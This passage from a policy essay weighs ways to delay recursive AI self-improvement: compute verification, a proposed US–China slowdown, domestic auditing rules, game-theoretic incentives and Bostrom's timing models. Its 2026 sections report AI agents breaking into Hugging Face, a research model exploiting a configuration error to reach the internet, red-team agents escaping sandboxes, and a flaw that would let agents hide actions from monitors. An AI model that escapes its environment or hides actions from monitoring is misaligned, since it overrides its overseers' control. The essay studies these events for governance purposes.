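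Clusters of about 1,000 chips may be the greater problem. They could reach the upper limit in under two weeks, and satellites might miss them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 1% of the lower figure would be enough for such a cluster. A cheat could also link small sites over the internet. Twenty-four sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $12 million and could reach the upper limit in a month if the connections did not slow the training. The draft therefore bans research on training across scattered sites.

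Breaking the limit once would not produce superintelligence, since DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much computation as the limit allows and is not superintelligent. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would become a serious threat only if it ran for a long time or had much better algorithms. The more effective the research ban is, the less it matters if inspectors miss a small cluster.

After finding the chips, inspectors would have to check what the chips are being used for. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to check the results. They could also require slow cables between the chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but still allow finished models to run. Slow cables would do little to stop an automated researcher from reading, planning and writing code, although it would need other chips for big experiments.

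Chips could eventually report on their own use, which would make inspections less intrusive. Current chips are not secure enough to do this if a government tries to tamper with them. Scher and colleagues expect the technology to take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could add it to existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, the agreement would rely on people at the site, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

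In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects technical and political barriers to verifying others, such as detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. Recursive self-improvement needs data centres, which are easier to inspect than drones. In his FAR.AI talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity and that some verification methods might not work. Governments could therefore probably verify a limit on very large training runs fairly soon, but nobody has shown that they could verify a limit on automated research.

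### A ten-year slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends slowing down. The nonprofit's widely read 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new scenario, called Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but do think people can slow it down until the world is ready.

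Plan A deals with recursive self-improvement directly. The two governments would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that AI would keep improving at closer to its historical pace, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an article about an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. Developers would have to publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including how they design, train and align their models. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels of capability. Rodriguez and Cox, who published the interview, write that economic growth would still roughly double every year, so the slowdown would be far from a standstill.

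*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that AI systems would help with alignment research and governance during the delay, and that people would hand over control once they were certain the systems were fully aligned. The world would also keep the option of going back through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", a name that suggests each side could destroy the other's chips. The summary lists seven ways the plan might fail, including the treaty falling through and verification proving harder to develop than expected.

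One weak point is that data centres serving customers would remain private. A company could most easily hide automated research there, because running a model as a researcher looks much like running it for a customer. The ban on intelligence explosions would therefore need a way to confirm that private data centres were actually serving customers.

#### Why not stop completely?

Plan A's authors also describe a longer shutdown, Plan S. One of them wrote in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Commenters there gave two reasons why the authors might still prefer a slowdown. The first is that the authors expect any treaty to break down eventually and the race to resume, so a delay is only worth having while alignment research is gaining on capabilities. The second is that they doubt people would know what to do with several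 more decades.

The first reason is strong if the treaty leaves the chips intact. A country that left a shutdown after 20 years could restart its data centres almost at once, perhaps with little more understanding of alignment than before. But the signatories could dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to respond. They decided against dismantling them because it would also deprive people of the AI systems that are already useful and fairly safe.

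One critic answered the second reason by suggesting that people could use the time to become more intelligent, for instance through genetic or medical enhancement, and then approach alignment with better judgement. Plan A's side replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would be very unlikely even within 60 years. A few enhanced researchers could come sooner, but some might join the race.

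Much of the disagreement is about how useful AI would be to alignment researchers. Suppose the alternatives are ten years of research under Plan A and 25 years under a shutdown. Plan A would produce more research only if its stronger AI systems made each year more than 2.5 times as productive as a year under the shutdown. That seems achievable for alignment problems where a score can measure progress, but much less likely for conceptual ones.

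#### Chips or algorithms?

Under Plan A, most progress would come from additional chips, while governments tried to hold back better algorithms. This fits what inspectors can observe, because new data centres are much easier to count than new ideas. But if the treaty collapsed, the world would already have far more computing power. A commenter proposed the reverse, which he called "Plan A*". Governments would restrict the supply of chips and accept that algorithms would improve slowly. He thought this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. It would leave fewer chips for a sudden race, but algorithms would be able to do more with each chip.

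Another critic objected to the publication rule. He argued that if researchers may share their ideas freely, somebody might discover and publish a way to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and limits on data centres would then achieve little. He wanted to make sharing advanced AI research a serious crime. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

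A third participant in the discussion pointed out another drawback of secrecy. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would learn of such a method, and each could run superintelligence in a hidden facility. So neither publishing the discovery nor keeping it secret would protect the deal, which would hold only if nobody made the discovery or if both governments were too afraid of misalignment to use it.

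Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if both sides can verify a deal, neither may want to sign it.

### Rules for a single country

Governments could take some steps without a treaty, and Chan and colleagues recommend starting by gathering better information. Companies use their most capable research systems internally first, so outsiders may not hear about them. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies have to measure.

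Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their research is done by AI systems, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they supervise these systems and what goes wrong. Companies could also report how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort.

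Reports alone would not show whether people really direct the research. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as American regulators keep inspectors at nuclear power plants. The auditors could check how often employees reject or change an AI system's plans and how long they spend reviewing each one. If employees approved nearly everything within seconds, the company would effectively be running a closed loop.

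Governments could also restrict how quickly companies expand automated research. A company might have to show that it can monitor its AI researchers before it uses more of them. Data centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. Some work might have to run on computers with no internet connection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated too, so regulators would need to test the isolation before relying on it.

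A limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period would come closest to preventing an intelligence explosion, but its effect depends on how low the limit is. Chan and colleagues assume that software quality currently doubles every 4.5 months. A limit set at that pace would prevent acceleration but still allow software to become more than six times better every year. To give alignment researchers more time than they have now, the limit would have to be well below today's pace.

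These measures would restrain only the companies of the country that adopted them. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse them to slow every company except a favoured one. But the measures would give governments inspectors, measurements and experience that an international agreement would need. The Institute for Progress's plan for thresholds on the riskiest automated research, for example, could not work without them.

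### When would the limits end?

Somebody also has to decide when it is safe to continue. When Conitzer's working group considered this question in October 2026, it had to return to the definition of recursive self-improvement, even though it was not negotiating a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. They leave the details open. The limits would stay in place unless the United States and China both agreed to change them.

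Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties includes a goal that would end the treaty once achieved. Their provisions on ending mostly cover how a country can leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not accept the withdrawal as valid.

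Finke compares possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country and whether they have worked before. Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. Everybody can tell when a fixed period is over, but its end date has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better, but countries could argue endlessly about whether it was sufficient.

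A concrete test would reduce disagreement about when to lift the limits, but it might measure the wrong thing. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the public was invited to try, several people succeeded within five days. If passing the first test had been the condition for lifting the limits, governments would have lifted them even though the defence could be broken.

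A period without accidents would also be weak evidence, because the limits might have prevented them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately. Finke also considers a joint international project, which would remove some of the pressure to race, but a country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

Finke recommends postponing the question. An agreement would last five years, and during that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The short notice is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, but it would also make leaving much easier than under the proposal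 by Scher and colleagues.

A five-year delay would help if alignment is moderately hard. In the model used earlier, with three years left and a problem that probably needs ten years of research, the delay raises the chance of success from 11% to 41%, and the two-year extension raises it to 50%. For a problem that probably needs a century, even seven extra years leave the chance at about 1%. Someone who believes alignment is that hard has strong reason to want the limits to continue when governments disagree.

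Finke also assumes a limit on training computation without a ban on research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model trained at the limit after five years would match one that would have needed about 240 times as much computation at the start. Progress would probably be slower because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Still, models trained within the limit would gradually become more capable while governments negotiated over whether to loosen it. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research as well.

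Finke imagines raising the limit in steps. Researchers could then test their alignment methods on slightly stronger models each time and stop if the methods failed. This would avoid lifting all the restrictions in a single decision, although methods that worked on weaker models might still fail on superintelligence.

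## Would developers and governments agree to it?

Even a limit that inspectors can check needs companies and governments to accept it. At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, some participants described the decision whether to start recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, and others disagreed. Conitzer built a small game to test when the description is right, and found that it depends on how dangerous recursive self-improvement is.

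### When does it pay to start the loop?

In Conitzer's game, two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start a recursive self-improvement loop. A player who starts one gains a benefit of 1, but each loop also causes an expected harm of h to both players. Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, on the same scale as the benefit.

Suppose two loops do twice the damage of one. Starting then changes a player's result by 1 − h, whatever the other player does. A player who cares only about its own result therefore starts if h is below 1 and abstains if h is above 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2h. When h is more than 1/2, this is worse than the 0 each would get if both abstained.

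| Harm | Both start | Only one starts (starter, other) | Neither starts | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1/4, harms add up | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each | Both start, and both gain |
| h = 3/4, harms add up | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| h = 3/2, harms add up | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Both abstain |
| h = 3/2, harms do not add up | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Either both start or both abstain |

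The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when h is between 1/2 and 1. If h is above 1, starting the loop would be a bad choice even for a player without rivals, so self-interested players would abstain without a treaty.

The harms might not add up, though. If either every such loop would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which, then a second loop would add no danger. With h at 3/2, a player should then abstain if they expect the other to abstain, but might as well start if they expect the other to start, since the danger is there anyway and their choice affects only the benefit. Conitzer thinks this is closer to the argument people sometimes give for going ahead.

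Conitzer compares AI developers to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Either tenant's candles could burn the house down, so a tenant who expects the other to light candles gains nothing by not lighting their own. It would be strange for two sensible people to both light candles in such a house, and Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles, which were safe, and each still expects the other to light candles now that only large ones are sold. AI developers may likewise expect everyone to press ahead because everyone always has.

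Each player needs assurance that the others will abstain. If the harm is the same however many players go ahead, abstaining is the better choice in a two-player case when the other player's chance of abstaining is more than 1/h. That threshold is 67% if h is 3/2, but only 10% if h is 10. It rises with more players. With five rivals who decide independently, each would have to be 92% likely to abstain if h is 3/2, and 63% if h is 10.

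Conitzer treats a rival's success as neither good nor bad in itself. If instead one country's military advantage is the other's loss, the advantages cancel out when both countries run loops and only the harm remains, so they face a prisoner's dilemma for any h between 0 and 1. When h is above 1, the results are the same as before. Rivalry makes moderate dangers much harder to manage, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to start a loop they expect to do them more harm than good.

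The belief that alignment is hard therefore makes agreement easier if the players share it. A player who gives the loop a 10% chance of destroying everything has an h above 1 if that loss would be more than ten times as large as the benefit. But a single optimist can prevent mutual restraint. If one player puts h at 1/4 and the other at 3/2, the optimist starts. If a second loop would add no further harm, the pessimist then starts too, because abstaining would no longer prevent any.

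The game also assumes that the loop starts at a distinct moment, as if someone pressed a button. Conitzer admits there may be no such moment, but suggests that people could create one by defining a clear red line. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A developer that thinks a rival will go ahead anyway behaves this way. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing together.

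OpenAI slowed down alone after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped some research uses of its frontier models, and in early August it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had also suspended some training and that its largest planned runs were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted the largest run on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

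On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this commitment and that Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Google's AI leadership also agreed within a day. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the exception, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

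Outside evaluators could give rivals some of the assurance they need, but evaluation does not slow anything down. Amodei's other two proposals require other people's consent, and the endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular speed.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, which they used to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

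Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not yet verified this as of 22 October.

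These pauses are better evidence than statements, because OpenAI lost time in a race by making them. They also show that a company can stop when its own systems alarm it. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to continue, and it resumed once it had better safeguards, a much easier condition to meet than solving alignment. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In the model used earlier, 25 extra days would raise the chance of solving the ten-year problem by less than half a percentage point, even if every developer had paused.

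### What governments did

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from Europe, Africa, Asia, Australia and Canada published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September 2026, which is available on the Finnish president's website. They asked companies to accept mandatory tests and independent evaluation before releasing models, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

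Such an institution could do much of what a treaty on recursive self-improvement would need. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The leaders also didn't explicitly ask for a slowdown. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. The countries that signed could still put pressure on the others, but they do not control the companies closest to recursive self-improvement.

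President Trump opposed restrictions at the time. Before receiving China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 24 September, he said he expected no new guardrails on AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that China took the same position. Two days later he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

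The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

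On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still be useful if companies later agreed to pace their research, because somebody would have to check whether they kept to the agreement.

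#### The Shenzhen summit

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 16 November, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

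In Shenzhen, Trump told an international audience that he would not allow regulation to hold AI back. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he then told an interviewer that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Back in Washington the next day, he announced that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

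In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The presidents therefore discussed AI within the deadline their governments had set, but neither AsiaOne nor KJZZ mentions a separate meeting of officials under the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

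An agreement about military decisions does not cover AI research, so a company could start recursive self-improvement without violating it. The incident channel is a little more relevant. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Those reporting rules could later help enforce limits on automated research, but the channel itself would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong.

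The new chip restrictions are the clearest example of a binding rule among these steps. They apply to American exporters and Chinese buyers, but don't limit what American companies may do with their own chips. None of the steps legally limits how far or how fast a company may automate its research.

### Reasons to expect little

Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. The stock market adds to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI companies' shares fell after Amodei's essay. Investment in AI may account for as much as 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a serious slowdown would also affect people who have nothing to do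 with AI.

Martin also describes fatalism in the industry, where many people believe that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. They therefore see an indefinite ban as pointless and talk about pacing instead. The belief is partly self-fulfilling because, in the version of the game where harms do not add up, players who are sure that someone else will start the loop have no reason to hold back.

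Competition between the United States and China also makes agreement harder. Chris McGuire, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues, VOA reports, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An American government that wants to keep its lead and a Chinese government that hopes to overtake it both have reasons to reject a freeze. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He could believe this and still support an agreement on military decisions, because it would not affect the race.

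Some people also suspect that the companies warn of danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Conitzer thinks some scepticism is healthy, but wonders whether any company would market a product by describing the damage it could do. The fall in share prices is also some evidence against this explanation. A more plausible suspicion is that a slowdown would suit the leading companies. If every company had to improve at the same pace, they would stay in front, and new competitors would have to pay for auditors and security that only large companies can easily afford.

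Suspicion that a proposal is self-interested affects whether others will agree to it, even if the proposal is good. A company that is behind will want to catch up before it accepts a limit. Giving something up is therefore more persuasive than publishing an essay. Two examples are Altman's statement that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing and the company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Even these sacrifices were modest, since Astra's replacement arrived within two months.

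### Reasons for hope

Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Governments might similarly begin by limiting very large training runs and leave out automated research, which is harder to inspect but matters most for recursive self-improvement.

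Other treaties show why verification matters. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 curbed battleship building, which is hard to hide, until Japan withdrew and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it.

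The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to mutual inspections in their 1987 treaty, 24 years after they set up a hotline, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled in between. That delay was survivable because warheads could not build better warheads by themselves. If recursive self-improvement could begin within a few years, an agreement on AI would have to progress from a hotline to mutual inspections many times faster.

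Recent events suggest that agreement might come faster. The United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, compared with eight months for the nuclear hotline. Trump went from expecting no guardrails to promising joint ones in eight weeks. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but in September its chief executive called for a slower pace. Public opinion may have contributed. KJZZ reports that Trump was under pressure over a growing number of technical failures in the United States, and that in the midterm elections voters of both parties had opposed unrestrained building of data centres.

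Opinions that change this quickly can change back. Trump rejected regulation and endorsed guardrails within about a day, so his statements don't reliably predict what he would sign. Such quick changes are better evidence that the question is still open than that an agreement is near.

### What this means for tractability

In the earlier comparison, preventing recursive self-improvement was a better project for the ten-year problem than speeding up alignment research by 30%, if prevention had more than about a 12% chance of securing a ten-year delay. To secure that delay, the American and Chinese governments would have to go from an undefined promise of guardrails to inspecting each other's data centres before recursive self-improvement begins. After the events of 2026, a 12% chance looks optimistic for any one campaign, though not absurd.

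A shorter delay would be easier to agree on but worth less. In the earlier example in which AI speeds up the last year of alignment research, a two-year delay raises the chance of success from 36% to 70%, while making all the research 30% faster raises it to 46%. Prevention is the better project if its chance of securing the delay exceeds about 30%, which is about two and a half times the chance required for the ten-year delay. A two-year pause could plausibly be that much more likely to be agreed, because governments could monitor and renew it without settling when AI will be safe, and companies could accept it without giving up their plans. But a 30% chance would still be high for something no government has proposed.

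Pauses that companies choose themselves are the easiest kind of prevention to obtain, and employees or outside evaluators may be able to prolong them. Pauses that last only weeks at one company do almost nothing directly for alignment research. Voluntary pauses could matter more as a signal to rivals. If OpenAI stopped for six months and let outsiders confirm it, other developers would have much more reason to believe it would keep an agreement.

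Prevention can be tractable even if its odds of success are low. The presidents have promised guardrails without deciding what they are, and their officials need a definition of a serious incident and rules for reporting one. A few specialists with a workable draft could have an unusually large influence on these decisions. Conitzer's game also suggests that the most valuable evidence would be whatever convinces the least worried developer or government, because further alarming people who already fear the loop changes little if a less worried rival is going to start it anyway. That evidence would have to come from someone the developer or government trusts.

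## What does delay cost?

Delay would have downsides even if every government agreed to it and every developer complied. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, which an aligned superintelligence might find ways to treat. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs these deaths against the danger of launching superintelligence too early. Although he has long been a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction, his models often support launching soon, sometimes at risks that most people would find shocking.

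How much harm delay does depends largely on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we decide matter. The impersonal view also counts the value of all the lives a long future could contain. Bostrom's models use a person-affecting view and include only people alive today.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and the risk adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Similarly, everyone alive today will die without some medical revolution, so forgoing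 superintelligence is not safe for them.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If x is the probability that it immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The 40 years is roughly how much longer the average person can expect to live, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. The 1,400-year figure assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. With these figures, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as x is below about 97%.

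Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, but the result depends heavily on it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The rule is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a delay, because it leaves out the option of launching later. It also gives extreme pessimists no reason to launch now. In the model used earlier, the hundred-year problem has a 0.02% chance of being solved in time, below the 3% the rule requires.

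### How long should people wait?

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Each year, safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, while people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The delay that gives people the longest expected life is

t = ln[p(m + k) / (m − n)] / k

Here p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, k is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m and n are the yearly death rates before the launch and after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help.

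Later versions add other features of real decisions. One discounts the future by 3% a year, because people often care less about years that are further away. Another also makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. A third adds risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. For a starting risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

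| Version of the model | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting and a life twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With discounting, a better life and risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

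The percentages are shares of the remaining risk, so a fall of 10% takes a 50% risk to 45% after one year.

In all four versions, the recommended wait is three or four years when research progresses quickly, but it varies widely when progress is slow. With 3% discounting, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years about as much as 18. The highest acceptable risk in the simple launch-or-never choice then falls from 97% to about 44%. A launch at 50% risk is no longer worthwhile, so people should wait decades even for slow progress. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 72%.

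However wonderful life after the launch might be, launching immediately is not always justified, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. But even in the risk-averse version, the best time to launch is while the danger is still serious. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that time comes when the risk reaches about 21%.

These figures are averages, and people's interests differ. An early launch suits old, sick or very poor people better, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally shorten the delay. One objection is that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, and that the young have more to lose. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less attractive in old age largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He also cites a study of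 hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Waiting would do less harm if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with an 80% starting risk, the best delay rises from 6.3 years to 18 if the death rate drops, without superintelligence, to that of healthy 20-year-olds. If the death rate doubles instead, the best delay falls to 2.6 years. Readers complained that Bostrom does not estimate how likely such advances are. If they are fairly likely, his main results exaggerate the harm of a long delay. Anyone who wants a long delay also has a reason to support research on ageing.

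### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, people can launch AGI at any time. Bostrom also considers a case in which AGI does not exist yet and safety research speeds up once it does, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. He assumes that research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

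Bostrom considers a case in which AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 10% a year until then. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If it is 80%, the best pause is three years. He also considers what people should do if they could make AGI arrive sooner. If the risk today is 20%, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If it is 50%, they should still build it immediately but pause for about four years. They should keep the five-year timeline only if the risk is higher.

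He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and slow down before fully deploying it.

Tests could improve the timing. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, but researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. The benefit disappears if companies or governments launch regardless of the results.

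This is the best argument for opposing an early halt while supporting a later pause, but it assumes that safety research will speed up greatly once AGI exists. The experiments on automated alignment research partly support that assumption on problems where researchers can score the results, but support it much less on problems where they need new concepts.

The models also put all the danger at launch, which fits recursive self-improvement badly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a company could close the self-improvement loop without releasing anything. To be "slow to berth", a developer would have to keep the new system from customers and also stop using it to build its successor.

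Finally, the best pauses are often longer than a single company could take without losing its lead. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so a 1.3-year pause would probably require the rivals' cooperation. The developers would have to negotiate terms and set up inspections beforehand, or most of the useful time would pass before the pause began. Someone who accepts Bostrom's strategy therefore still has reason to work on prevention now, by preparing for a later pause.

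### If future generations count

Bostrom sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether people live in a simulation and whether digital minds matter morally, and leaves the impersonal view to future work. He also points out that nobody fully controls the timing of AGI and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom's earlier work shows how much the impersonal view could change the answer. He now describes his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* as finding that even very long delays in developing technology can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. The online essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* calls that paper the intellectual foundation for treating extinction as far worse than ordinary harms.

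If civilisation could have a very long future, even a small reduction in extinction risk could justify a long delay. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 1% of that future, or ten million years. A delay of a decade or a century would lose very little by comparison.

#### An illustrative example

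A simple rule makes the difference between the two views clear. On the person-affecting view, a year's delay means that some people die before they can benefit, but the others have a better chance of surviving the launch. If the years people live while waiting are short compared with what they stand to gain, it is worth waiting as long as

(yearly fall in risk) / (chance of surviving a launch now) > yearly death rate

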